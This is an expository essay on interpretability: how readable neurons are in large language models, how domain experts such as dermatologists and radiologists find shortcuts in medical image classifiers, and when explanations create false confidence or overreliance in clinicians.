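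The essay estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A neuron can have positive or negative activations, and each sign is a pole.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many poles that appear to mix jobs have a traceable history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

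Earlier estimates were much lower. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Part of the change reflects better tools and newer models, but part depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata warns that the percentages vary with that definition and calls the argument a working hypothesis.

Other papers support parts of the case. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage and was right 95% of the time. However, the comparison passages were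 random. Telling text about Colorado from random text is much easier than telling it from text about Utah, and a precise description would have to let the model do both.

The third paper comes from Anthropic, whose researchers had turned away from neurons in 2023. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fired on text about password-cracking software and on text about the Bible, but in both cases it made the word "John" more likely, in the first for the program John the Ripper and in the second for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

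A neuron that is readable in this sense could still contain a shortcut. For example, a neuron might fire on both chest drains and the visible edge of a collapsed lung, and make "pneumothorax" more likely in both cases. Its effect on the output is clear, but a radiologist would recognize the lung edge as a sign of the disease and the drain as a sign of its treatment. The radiologist would need to see both triggers to notice the problem.

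Critics also doubt the broader claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally.

The number of neurons is a more practical obstacle. The post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each word piece to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, even though the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need almost 800 hours to read the neurons the largest model needed for a single word piece.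 Explaining one particular answer may take far fewer neurons, but software would have to choose them, and the expert would depend on that choice.

Software has also chosen most of the features used in applications so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a similarity search to pick neurons that detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

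### Five doctoral students and a news classifier

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini's *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that shows what a feature display for domain experts might look like. For each feature in a model that sorts text into categories, SAEfarer calculates how often the model misclassifies the texts that activate the feature. A user can search, for example, for the features whose texts are most often science articles that the model labels as business, and then read the passages that activate each one. An insurance or fraud analyst could do the same kind of search on claims.

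Five PhD students in interpretability and related research tried the tool, and all of them already knew about sparse autoencoders. After a tutorial and some practice, each spent 30 minutes using it to explore a model that sorts news into four topics, then gave feedback in an interview. The study did not measure whether they found real faults.

The students liked the rankings but had problems that domain experts would probably have too. The tool showed only a few words around each activation, so the students sometimes could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the article had the wrong label. Some features had no clear meaning, and others did not respond when a student typed in a passage that should have activated them. One student thought the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

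Showing whole documents would fix the first problem, and an analyst who knows the subject would have an advantage over the students there. The other problems come from the features themselves. An analyst without machine-learning training might find these harder to recognise, because the screen looks the same when a feature fails to respond to a cue as when the model does not use that cue.

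## When have domain experts found real flaws in a model?

Some of the clearest successes come from counterfactual images, which experts can use without interpreting features or heatmaps. Software alters an image just enough to change the model's prediction, and the expert describes what changed. For example, a dermatologist can compare two versions of the same mole, one that the model classifies as benign and one that it classifies as malignant, and describe the difference in everyday dermatological terms.

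### Five skin-cancer classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited how five classifiers distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps, DeepDerm and ModelDerm came out of academic research, and SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition. The audit required the models' weights, which the developers of some other well-known classifiers declined to share.

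For each classifier, the researchers trained two image generators, one on magnified photographs taken through a dermatoscope and one on ordinary photographs. Training adjusted each generator to make this sum as small as possible:

L = L(realism) + 3 × L(similarity) + L(prediction)

The realism term grows when a second network, the discriminator, can distinguish the altered images from real photographs. The similarity term grows when the generator cannot recover the original photograph from the altered one. The prediction term grows when the classifier's output is far from a target such as a 95% chance of melanoma. The factor of 3 limits how much the image may change. An earlier version of the method used 100, and DeGrave and colleagues lowered it until the changes were large enough to see.

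Each generator then made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of the same photographs. The researchers dropped pairs that did not change the classifier's prediction, and two dermatologists rejected images with obvious artefacts. To compare the classifiers fairly, the researchers kept only photographs that passed both checks for all five classifiers, which left 192 photographs and 960 pairs.

The two dermatologists worked through the pairs independently, in random order, without knowing which version was meant to look malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and listed every difference they saw. At first they typed the differences in their own words. After each had reviewed 100 pairs, the team grouped these terms into a menu, though the dermatologists could still add new ones. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would have taken each dermatologist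 about 24 hours.

| What differed | Effect on the classifiers | Is it a sound cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, with one exception | Yes |
| Irregular pigment network in the lesion | Towards melanoma in three classifiers | Yes |
| More hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in magnified images | Doubtful: it may show where on the body the lesion is |
| More visible grooves in the surrounding skin | Towards benign in Scanoma and ModelDerm | Doubtful: it may reflect age, sun exposure or location |
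| Pinker image | Towards benign in some classifiers, melanoma in others | No: it probably reflects lighting or the camera |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma in ordinary photographs | No: it may reflect lighting or skin tone |

Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the ordinary photographs. It was most prominent in SIIM-ISIC, a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The altered images can't show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to dim lighting, but either would be a serious fault in a product for the general public.

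DeGrave and colleagues also made heatmaps for these classifiers with Grad-CAM and two other methods. The heatmaps showed little except that a classifier might be using the lesion. They could not distinguish between pigment, redness and irregular borders, which all occupy the same spot.

The dermatologists and the classifiers mostly agreed on which image in a pair looked more malignant. But ModelDerm agreed with the dermatologists less often than chance on magnified images, which were absent from its training data. Scanoma agreed with them best, although other classifiers were more accurate, so a model can match experts' judgments more closely than another and still be worse at the task. These figures compare each dermatologist with a classifier and don't show how often the two dermatologists agreed with each other, which would be a better guide to whether another dermatologist would report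 the same flaws.

Both dermatologists co-wrote the paper, and one, Roxana Daneshjou, is an assistant professor of both dermatology and biomedical data science, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The audit is strong evidence that dermatological knowledge can expose flaws in a model when the expert works closely with engineers, but weaker evidence about what a dermatologist with no technical background could find.

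### Testing the pink tint

The dermatologists' list was a set of hypotheses about what the classifiers used. Colour was the easiest to test, because software can shift a photograph's colour without changing anything else. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of all 20,260 magnified photographs and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had implied. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, which is on a scale from 0 to 1.

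The finding about skin texture was never tested by changing skin grooves alone, because no existing tool could add or remove them without changing something else. It rests only on the altered images and a few examples, such as a photograph of a harmless lesion that Scanoma classified as melanoma. In the "benign" version of that photograph, the surrounding skin had more prominent grooves, but the lesion was also lighter.

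### How the generator can mislead the expert

The expert sees only what the generator changed, so a generator that changes features the classifier doesn't use will produce false leads. DeGrave and colleagues demonstrated this by training a classifier on photographs without red dots, so nothing in its training taught it to use them. They then added a red dot to every melanoma in the generator's training photographs.

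In the original version of the method, the discriminator compares each altered image with real photographs that receive the same prediction. The real photographs that the classifier called melanoma mostly had dots, so adding a dot made an altered image look more realistic. The generator learned to alter the dot, and a dermatologist would have concluded that the classifier relied on it. When DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator to compare altered images with real photographs regardless of their prediction, the generator stopped altering the dot.

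The researchers also showed the dermatologists two altered images, rather than one altered image and the original, so any change the generator made to every picture would appear in both. They replaced the generator's original design, which had blurred away hairs and drawn faint lines across the skin. With the old design, the dermatologists could not have noticed the effect of hair.

The generator produces some differences more readily than others, so a frequent difference isn't necessarily important. It may never produce rare objects, such as a sticking plaster. The dermatologists also could record only what they noticed and had words for.

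### Eyeliner, collarbones and pale eyelids

The two images in a pair from the skin-cancer audit can differ in several ways at once, and the expert has to separate those differences. Google researchers did part of that work in advance with a generator called StylEx, which learns to reproduce an image while preserving the classifier's prediction, and then changes one attribute at a time. Software ranks the attributes by how strongly they change the prediction, and a panel of experts interprets the top ones. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a panel with technical, medical and "socio-technical" members. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) summarize the results in an article with the same title.

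The project covered eight prediction tasks on photographs of the outer eye or retina and on chest X-rays. Some tasks served as checks because doctors already knew what to expect. The method found the spoke-like marks of a cataract, widened retinal veins in smokers, and an enlarged left side of the heart in abnormal X-rays.

Two findings suggested confounding, where the attribute and the condition occur together because of a third factor. One classifier estimated haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, from photographs of the eye. Thicker eyeliner lowered its estimate. Women wear more eyeliner than men and tend to have less haemoglobin, so the classifier had probably learned to use eyeliner as a sign of the patient's sex.

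The other finding concerned a classifier that predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. Its prediction changed with the apparent position of the collarbones, which depends on whether the X-ray machine is in front of a patient in bed or behind a standing patient. The researchers checked the data and found that the racial mix differed between the two kinds of X-ray in the direction they expected. The classifier may therefore have been detecting how hospitals had X-rayed patients, though the check does not prove that this was the whole explanation.

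A third finding might reflect real biology. Paler eyelid margins raised a classifier's estimate of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. Earlier research had linked diabetes to disease of the oil glands in the eyelids, so the panel considered this worth investigating. Someone would still have to examine patients to find out whether pale eyelid margins indicate high blood sugar.

The panel sorted its findings into known associations, associations with some support in the literature, new associations, and likely confounding. An altered image shows that eyeliner changes the prediction, but deciding whether that is a flaw requires knowledge of medicine and of who wears eyeliner. Lang and Cole-Lewis write that neither technical nor clinical experts alone would have been likely to find such associations. That is plausible for the collarbone finding, but they don't describe comparing the panel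 with one made up of only one kind of expert.

Neither project tested whether experts find more flaws with altered images than with heatmaps. The closest comparison that Ud Din and colleagues describe is a randomized study by Mertes and colleagues, in which 118 people saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of attribution map. Those who saw counterfactual images reported better understanding and greater trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts.

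### Models that a doctor can read directly

Engineers can also build a model simple enough to read without a separate display. The best-known example is the pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models on the same kind of records. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model made of rules revealed the asthma pattern. The team decided not to use the network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned other dangerous ones that nobody could see.

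Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with an additive model. It computes the risk of death from a sum:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that depends on one field, such as age, and each fⱼₖ is a small heatmap that depends on two. A doctor can look at all of them. These graphs are the model itself, so they represent it exactly, whereas a SHAP chart approximates how a complicated model handled one patient.

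Suppose β₀ is −3, being 80 years old adds 1.2, and asthma subtracts 0.4. The total of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. A doctor who sees the graph for asthma can set its contribution to zero, which raises the total to −1.8 and the risk to 14%. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining might not work as well, because the model could learn the same effect from related fields, such as wheezing. Even 14% may be too low. The asthma patients in the records received intensive care, so their outcomes can't be used to tell how dangerous pneumonia would be without it.

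Being readable did not make the model less accurate. On records of about 14,000 patients, its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. But each record had only 46 fields, all with a medical meaning, and a radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for one pixel of an X-ray.

*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested whether doctors can read such graphs. Twelve clinicians reviewed eight graphs from a model trained on a clinical task and judged whether statements about the graphs were true. They were right 83% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and did worse on more complex graphs. This shows that most clinicians can read the graphs, but the asthma case also required recognizing that a correctly read graph was medically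 wrong.

One readable design for image models compares each new case with stored examples. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024) present one such model in *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound diagnosis*. It scores a breast lesion by its similarity to typical benign and malignant lesions with biopsy results, and shows the radiologist how much each match contributed to the predicted risk. In a study with nine radiologists, the junior ones tended to do better with the system, while the senior ones became more confident.

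### What happens when an expert corrects a concept

A concept-based model lets an expert correct its intermediate estimates as well as read them. In the standard design, called a concept bottleneck, one part of the model estimates whether an image shows each of several named findings. A second part predicts the diagnosis from those estimates. A radiologist who notices that the estimate for a lesion's margin is wrong can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes.

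If the second part is a weighted sum, correcting concept j from the model's estimate qⱼ to the true value cⱼ changes the score by (cⱼ − qⱼ) × wⱼ, where wⱼ is the concept's weight. Suppose a spiculated (spiky) margin adds 3 to the score for cancer, an upright orientation adds 2, and the starting value is −1. The lesion is a cancer with a spiculated margin and a flat orientation, and the model gets both concepts wrong.

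| Correction | Margin | Orientation | Total score | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +2 | 1 | 73% |
| Orientation only | 0 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| Margin only | +3 | +2 | 4 | 98% |
| Both | +3 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that correcting only some of a model's mistakes can make its prediction worse than correcting none. For example, if a model gets a lesion's orientation wrong but a second mistake cancels out the first, a radiologist who corrects only the orientation makes the diagnosis wrong.

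Developers have tried to train this problem away, and Lai and colleagues examined whether that makes corrections more useful. They measured a model's loss, a penalty that is larger when the model gives the right diagnosis a lower probability. A correction can raise the loss (harm) or lower it (gain). On average,

loss after correction = loss before + harm − gain

Suppose two models both start with an average loss of 0.60. Corrections to the first produce a harm of 0.05 and a gain of 0.15, for a final loss of 0.50. Corrections to the second produce a harm of 0.02 and a gain of 0.06, for a final loss of 0.56. The second model looks safer to correct, but the expert's corrections improve it less.

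In a breast ultrasound study, researchers simulated corrections by replacing models' estimates with descriptors that two experienced readers had assigned, in every combination except correcting all six. One training method, designed to protect against the worst corrections, reduced the harm from corrections but reduced the gain by more in all 21 comparisons. Both methods compared had the same starting predictions, so the difference reflects how the models respond to corrections. If correcting such a model's estimate of the lesion's margin barely changes the diagnosis, a radiologist may conclude that the diagnosis is robust, when the model has only learned to respond weakly to corrections.

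### Eight radiologists and 300 ultrasound cases

The largest recent test of concepts with radiologists is *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026). Its system, IBUS, takes as inputs the image and six standard descriptors of a lesion, including its shape, margin and orientation. Unlike a concept bottleneck, IBUS can bypass the descriptors and use the image directly, so they do not fully account for its answer.

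Eight radiologists assessed 300 cases alone. More than two weeks later, they described each lesion with the six descriptors and then saw the system's probability of cancer, its three most likely BI-RADS grades and a heatmap.

| Who decided | Cancers caught | Benign lesions recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 67.9% | 83.0% | 75.2% |
| Radiologists with IBUS | 74.0% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
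| IBUS alone | 84.6% | 70.8% | 78.0% |

The radiologists caught more cancers without raising more false alarms. But the study never tested the probability alone, so it can't show whether the descriptors or heatmaps helped. The radiologists also did the assisted reading second, and filling in six descriptors may have made them look more carefully before they saw the system's output.

In a separate exercise, the radiologists reviewed the descriptors that experts had originally assigned and changed any they thought were wrong. The researchers then ran IBUS again with the revised descriptors. Performance rose with some radiologists' revisions and fell with others', and most of the differences were not significant. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the system tolerates disagreement between readers, but it also means that an expert's corrections had little measurable effect on performance.

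The descriptors did affect the system's predictions. When the researchers retrained it without the margin descriptors, its AUROC on the main test sets fell from 0.824 to 0.781. In one cancer, deleting the word "indistinct" lowered the predicted probability by 0.744. Corrections may therefore have large effects in a few cases, but help in some and hurt in others, so the average would barely change.

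The study is also unclear on whether the radiologists used the heatmaps as a check. According to the main text, they changed their assessments only when the heatmap highlighted relevant regions. But in one case in the appendix, all eight radiologists thought the heatmap had highlighted the wrong region, and all four junior radiologists still switched from benign to malignant. The malignant assessment was correct, but the junior radiologists seem to have followed the model's prediction despite the heatmap.

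Checking whether a model's outputs conflict is simpler and may prove more useful. IBUS gives each lesion both a BI-RADS grade and a probability of cancer, and these sometimes conflict, as when a lesion gets the "benign" grade of 2 but a probability above 50%. After Zhong and colleagues set aside such conflicts, no cancers remained among the lesions graded 2, and no benign lesions among those graded 5. A radiologist could notice these conflicts without knowing any machine learning. The researchers have not yet tested whether flagging them prevents errors in practice.

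### Heatmaps and concepts in prostate MRI

Prostate MRI is a rare case where attribution maps and concept-based explanations can be compared on similar work. Ud Din and colleagues describe two studies by Gulum and colleagues, each with ten radiologists. In one, attribution maps did not improve lesion detection. In the other, the radiologists found the maps hard to understand, did not trust them and saw no clinical use for them, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. Hamm and colleagues gave seven radiologists interactive concept-based explanations and reported better understanding, more trust and more accurate scores on PI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a prostate lesion looks.

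The contrast fits the idea that experts work better with explanations in their own terms. But the studies used different systems and designs, and Gulum's maps may have failed because they were inaccurate. Ud Din and colleagues list none of the three studies among those that tested whether clinicians accept wrong predictions, so the concepts may have helped radiologists score lesions without helping them notice the model's mistakes.

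The other evidence for concept-based explanations is mostly opinion. In a study by Bashir and colleagues at six hospitals, 46 clinicians judged explanations of fetal growth scans useful in about three quarters of cases. These ratings are encouraging for adoption, but they don't measure how many errors the clinicians caught.

### What the successful audits had in common

The skin-cancer and StylEx projects are published successes, and unsuccessful searches for flaws are less likely to be published. Neither project tested which parts of its method mattered by removing them one at a time. Still, both differ from the disappointing heatmap trials in several ways that probably contributed to their success.

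The dermatologists had enough time and saw 192 pairs from each classifier, whereas Jabbour's clinicians saw only three cases from a biased model. The dermatologists also only had to describe differences, while the clinicians had to make diagnoses. A pink tint, for example, appeared in at most 42% of a classifier's magnified pairs. An expert could easily dismiss such an effect as a quirk in three images but would find it hard to miss in 100.

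The experts also used their own vocabulary. The dermatologists wrote freely before anyone gave them a list of terms, so they could report hair and skin grooves, which an engineer might not have thought to include. A radiologist limited to six fixed descriptors can correct the description of a margin but cannot record that the model is responding to the scanner.

Engineers did a large share of the work. Training one generator for the skin-cancer audit took a week to a month on a single graphics processor, and the red-dot problem needed someone who understood the discriminator. Domain experts working alone could not have built the display or known when to distrust it.

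The last requirement is a test that does not depend on the display. Some findings have been tested this way much more thoroughly than others.

| Suspicion | Independent test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skin classifiers use colour balance | Shifted the colour of 20,260 photographs | Confirmed |
| Two skin classifiers use skin grooves | None available | Open |
| The race classifier uses the X-ray view | Compared the racial mix of the two views | Consistent, but not proof |
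| The haemoglobin classifier uses eyeliner as a sign of sex | None described | Likely |
| Pale eyelids indicate high blood sugar | Needs a study of patients | Open |

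## When do explanations create false confidence?

An explanation creates false confidence if it makes a doctor surer of the model's answer than the evidence justifies. A doctor with one patient and one heatmap has to decide on the spot how much to rely on the heatmap, whereas the dermatologists who audited the skin-cancer classifiers compared hundreds of images, and engineers could test some of what the dermatologists had noticed.

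### How much a sensible heatmap is worth

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. Its heatmap looks sensible in 80% of the cases where the model is right, but also in 60% of those where it is wrong. For 1,000 predictions, the numbers are:

| | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Chance that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible map | 720 | 60 | 720 / 780 = 92.3% |
| Odd map | 180 | 40 | 180 / 220 = 81.8% |

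A sensible map raises the chance that the model is right from 90% to about 92%, so it should barely increase anyone's confidence in the prediction. An odd map lowers the chance only to about 82%. Even then, people as skilled as the clinicians in Jabbour's trial, who were right 73% of the time on their own, would probably do better to accept the prediction.

The calculation is easier to generalize with odds:

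odds after seeing the map = odds before × P(appearance | right) / P(appearance | wrong)

Before anyone sees the map, the odds that the model is right are 9 to 1. A sensible map raises them to 12 to 1 (9 × 0.8 / 0.6), and an odd map lowers them to 4.5 to 1 (9 × 0.2 / 0.4). An odd map would mean that this model is probably wrong only if odd maps were more than nine times as common among its wrong predictions as among its right ones. For example, if 60% of wrong predictions and 5% of right ones had odd maps, an odd map would lower the chance that the model was right from 90% to 43%.

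Better-looking maps help only if they change this ratio. Suppose a developer tidies the maps until 95% look sensible for correct and incorrect predictions alike. The odds that a prediction is right then stay at 9 to 1 whatever its map looks like, but almost every prediction comes with a reassuring map.

Weak evidence can still help a hospital decide what to double-check. A second reader who looked only at the 220 cases with odd maps would review 22% of the predictions and see 40% of the errors. But the model would be right in 180 of those cases, so the reader might soon start to ignore odd maps. A hospital could estimate the two rates for its own model by having radiologists rate heatmaps from past cases without telling them which predictions were right.

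### Can the reader check the answer?

In the example, 60 wrong predictions have sensible maps and 180 right ones have odd maps. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives both problems as reasons why explanations so often fail to improve decisions. If a model is wrong for a plausible reason, the explanation does not reveal the error. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a reader who notices may reject the correct answer. Even a more careful reader has to solve the case from scratch.

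Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If a model's answer is only that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check it. If the answer also includes the path, anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are similar, in that they take very long to solve but little time to check once someone supplies a solution.

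Whether highlighted text helps in this way depends on the question. A reader can confirm where Albert Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects isn't enough to show that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Some explanations can also verify only one of the possible answers. A valid path through a maze proves that there is a way out, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is none.

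To support their argument, Fok and Weld collected 29 comparisons from earlier studies and asked whether a person and a model together did better than either alone. Explanations clearly had this effect only in the five comparisons where Fok and Weld judged that people could use the explanation to verify the answer. In three others, the pair also did better than either alone, but so did pairs in which the person saw only predictions and confidence scores. These results fit the theory perfectly, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were published. Their standard is also demanding, since an explanation could help people catch more errors without the pair outperforming a very accurate model.

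On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A path through a maze is useful even if the model found its answer in some other way. But an auditor would learn nothing from such a path about how the model works. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions, and they think faithful explanations may be more useful for debugging and auditing a model as a whole.

No explanation lets people verify an answer that the evidence does not determine. For example, nobody can confirm from a defendant's record that the defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can confirm the risk scores that child-protection workers see, either.

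### Experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and a person dislikes an error as much as losing five minutes. If checking catches every error, it is worth 30 seconds of effort (0.1 × 300 seconds). If solving the problem alone takes 60 seconds and checking the answer with an explanation takes 50, the person will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation that cuts the check to ten seconds makes checking worthwhile. The 50-second check also becomes worthwhile if an error is as bad as losing ten minutes, because checking is then worth 60 seconds.

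Earlier studies often used explanations that took about as much effort to check as doing the task. For example, reading a model's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question can take as long as reading the passage. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort and benefits of checking in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI.

| What the researchers varied or measured | Participants | Result |
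|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the maze | 340 | Explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes but reduced it on harder ones |
| Difficulty of the explanation (two studies) | 340 and 286 | Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more |
| Payment for a correct answer | 114 | Higher pay reduced overreliance |
| The money value people put on explanations | 76 | People valued explanations more when mazes were harder and when explanations were easier to follow |

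(The numbers add up to more than 731, so some participants must count towards more than one study.)

These results are good evidence for the verification argument because the researchers deliberately varied how much effort checking took, while Fok and Weld could only compare studies that differed in many ways. The results also show that explanations can reduce overreliance without anything added to force people to think.

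### Do professionals get explanations they can check?

Few explanations in professional work are as easy to check as a path through a maze. A heatmap over a lung shows where to look but not whether the shadow there is pneumonia, so the radiologist still has to make the diagnosis. A box around a small nodule is easier to check, because a radiologist who had overlooked the nodule may be able to confirm it at a glance. But the absence of a box does not rule out a nodule. Prinster's results fit this pattern. Boxes made physicians more accurate than showing them similar X-rays did when the advice was right, but not when it was wrong.

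Professionals have two advantages over people paid to solve mazes. Fok and Weld point out that checking an answer requires knowing what a correct one looks like, so a cardiologist may be able to check an explanation that a lay person cannot. Professionals' decisions also have higher stakes, which should make more checking worthwhile.

Time pressure works against both advantages. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which time limits made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone but not when they had AI advice, because they relied on the advice. That reliance helps when the advice is good, but a hurried clinician is probably less likely to notice when it is bad.

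The maze results therefore probably apply only to professional tasks where the explanation gives the expert something they can quickly check. In Kayser's study, written explanations caused less overreliance when a heatmap accompanied them, perhaps because the two are quick to compare. A more direct test would give radiologists the same advice but vary how easy the explanations are to check.

### Feeling informed

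A clear display can also make people think they understand more than they do. Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the machine*, interviewed ten eye specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists about AI analyses of eye scans. Ud Din and colleagues report that these clinicians often overrated their understanding of the outputs, but give no figure for the gap.

In the same study, when the AI was wrong about a complex case, explanations appropriately lowered experienced clinicians' trust. Less experienced clinicians had mixed reactions.

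Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, measured the effects of increasingly detailed explanations. The participants were 17 radiologists, five oncologists and six others who help diagnose breast cancer. They classified sets of ten images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with four successive displays.

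| Display | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicted class | 73.6% |
| Class and probabilities | 74.1% |
| Class, probabilities and tumour location | 66.3% |
| As above, with areas of high and low confidence marked | 66.8% |

The clinicians performed better with each of the four displays than when working alone, but adding the tumour's location lowered their performance by about seven points. They seem not to have noticed, since their ratings of trust, understandability and the AI's accuracy were about the same with that display as with the simplest one. They did find the most detailed display harder to understand, and they took longer to use it.

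The displays always came in the same order, so tiredness or a harder set of images may explain part of the fall. Ud Din and colleagues count the study as evidence that explanations can make clinicians accept wrong answers, but Rezaeian and colleagues do not report results separately for right and wrong predictions. The explanations could just as well have made clinicians reject right answers. The model had scored 81% in earlier testing, and if it did equally well on these images, the clinicians would have been more accurate by always agreeing with it.

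Overreliance is clearer in a study of COVID-19 patients by Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* Ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, judged whether a model was right about which patients should go to hospital and which could stay at home. Each clinician saw ten patients, with three explanations for each: SHAP scores, a small decision tree, and a diagram of linked probabilities from a second model. Half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were. They still agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, and every clinician agreed with at least 70%.

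That figure covers both right and wrong predictions, although the review by Ud Din and colleagues gives the impression that it covers only the wrong ones. The clinicians agreed with the model in 86 of 100 judgments, 50 of which were about right predictions. Even if they accepted all 50 right predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

Nobody judged the predictions without explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations caused this. The five correct predictions always came first, which may have built trust. The "correct" answer was also just the hospital's decision at the time. Interviews with two of the clinicians suggested that many of the misclassified patients were borderline cases, so agreeing with those predictions was more defensible than missing an obvious error would have been.

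Bergomi and colleagues also found that more experienced clinicians tended to agree with more of the predictions. The three who said they were familiar with AI agreed with the fewest, 70–80%. The two sceptics each agreed with 90%, so their scepticism did not prevent high agreement.

Results from larger studies are also mixed. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 experiments, each with at least 30 health professionals. Of the 13 that measured whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. Explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice in three studies, but in two others, clinicians who saw explanations of wrong advice trusted it less. The review also cites an experiment in which experts who found the explanations useful performed worse.

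### Shuffled explanations for insulin doses

A nonsensical explanation would do no harm if clinicians ignored it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight clinicians, four of them junior. The clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases three times, at least a week apart. The researchers compared these doses with those of a panel of three specialists.

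| What the clinicians saw | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's data | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Data and recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Data, recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explanation listed the ten factors that mattered most, such as earlier blood-sugar readings and insulin doses. It raised confidence slightly more than the recommended dose had, but its effect on accuracy was small and not statistically significant. Practice could also account for some of the improvement, since the clinicians always saw the explanations last.

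For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations so that each factor was shown with another factor's contribution. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense, and the clinicians were not told about the change. The earlier benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for the junior clinicians. These clinicians were evidently reading the explanations, whereas the fraud analysts did about as well with fake explanations as with real ones.

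The size of the harm is hard to judge because the benefit score combines accuracy with confidence, so clinicians lose points if a nonsensical explanation makes them less confident, even though that reaction is reasonable. The researchers also left the recommended doses unchanged, so the test shows that a bad explanation can make good advice less useful. It does not show whether a good explanation can persuade people to accept bad advice, which is the greater danger for an auditor.

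The way He and colleagues built the real explanations could create that danger. Like LIME, their method uses regression to estimate each factor's contribution, but it also penalizes contributions that conflict with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient had received less insulin before lunch and had higher blood sugar afterwards. According to the original explanation, this combination had lowered the next recommended dose. The researchers treated this as a mistake in the explanation, and after they added the penalties, the new explanation was that the combination had raised the dose.

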